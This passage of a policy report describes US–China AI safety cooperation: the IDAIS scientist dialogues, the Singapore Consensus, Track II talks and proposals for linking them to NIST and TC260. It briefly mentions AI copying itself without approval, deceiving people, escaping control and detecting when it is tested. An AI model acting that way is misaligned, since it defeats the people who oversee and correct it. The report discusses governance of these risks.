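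Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests an even smaller first step, which he calls "selective sharing". The two sides would exchange limited information about incidents, starting with cases that are already public, and work out detailed rules later. Officials could begin with the Hugging Face break-in at their next meeting. The risk is that they would only ever discuss public cases, which both governments already know about.

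### What have scientists achieved together?

Scientists from the two countries have worked together without waiting for their governments. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written papers with Chinese colleagues more often than with those from any other foreign country, according to a study by Bucknall and colleagues, whose data end before 2023. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started near Oxford in October 2023.

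| Meeting | Main result |
|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | A call for safety institutes, emergency plans and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | A statement on AI that deceives people and escapes their control |
| London, April 2026 | A warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

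Xue Lan took part in the Venice meeting on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for independent audits of developers' safety claims. In London, the scientists warned that groups with little technical skill might within a year be able to use some state-level cyberattack methods, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

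Neither government appears to have adopted any of these statements. The red lines have come closest, because researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory used them in the 45° law. They could still reach Chinese rules through Zhou Bowen's working group at TC260. China formed CnAISDA five months after the Venice call for safety institutes, but Chinese groups had been competing for that role before the meeting. Both governments paid more attention to AI hacking after the London statement, but Anthropic had announced Mythos that same month, and a model that can break into banks probably influenced them more than the statement did.

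The dialogues have been running for only a short time, which makes them hard to judge. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The first Pugwash conference met in 1957, six years before the first treaty limiting nuclear tests, but an agreement on AI may be needed sooner than that.

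The Singapore Consensus involves more people and goes into more technical detail. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, which followed a meeting in Singapore that May. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all taking part as individuals. The original three priorities were assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds a fourth, preparing society for attacks and failures that nobody prevented.

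Casper and Mindermann recommend loss-of-control research into tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. They also want better ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. A companion report sets out ten principles for agents, including giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task and making sure that people can interrupt it.

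The contributors include two people from CAICT, but nobody from an American government agency or from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make some of the most capable open-weight models. The consensus is explicitly "not a policy document", and no government has to act on it. It also says that companies could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had. If so, more research won't be enough, because someone has to make companies use those methods.

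Track II meetings have lasted longer than the official talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 12 rounds since 2019, funded by private foundations. Their most useful product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. They published it in 2024 and updated it in January 2026. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI.

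China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, argues that this kind of cooperation has grown while official cooperation collapsed. But Xiao says that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. Both may be right, since a small circle of senior scholars keeps meeting, while younger researchers worry that joining them could make it harder to travel or get a visa later.

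Li also explains why so little of this work reaches governments. In Washington, the people who attend these meetings and the people who brief Congress on China mostly work in separate organisations with different funders. There is no procedure for passing the glossary to NIST, the American standards agency. Chinese participants are closer to their government, but that closeness makes Americans trust the joint work less.

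Li's most practical suggestion is for NIST and TC260 each to appoint someone to follow the unofficial talks and pass on anything useful. This would need no treaty and very little money. Li also wants governments to hire people from these meetings, as Britain did when it made Jade Leung, formerly of an Oxford research centre on AI governance, chief technology officer of its AI safety institute. That would be harder in Washington, because if the head of CAISI lost his job for having worked at Anthropic, an official who had spent years meeting Chinese scientists could lose theirs too.
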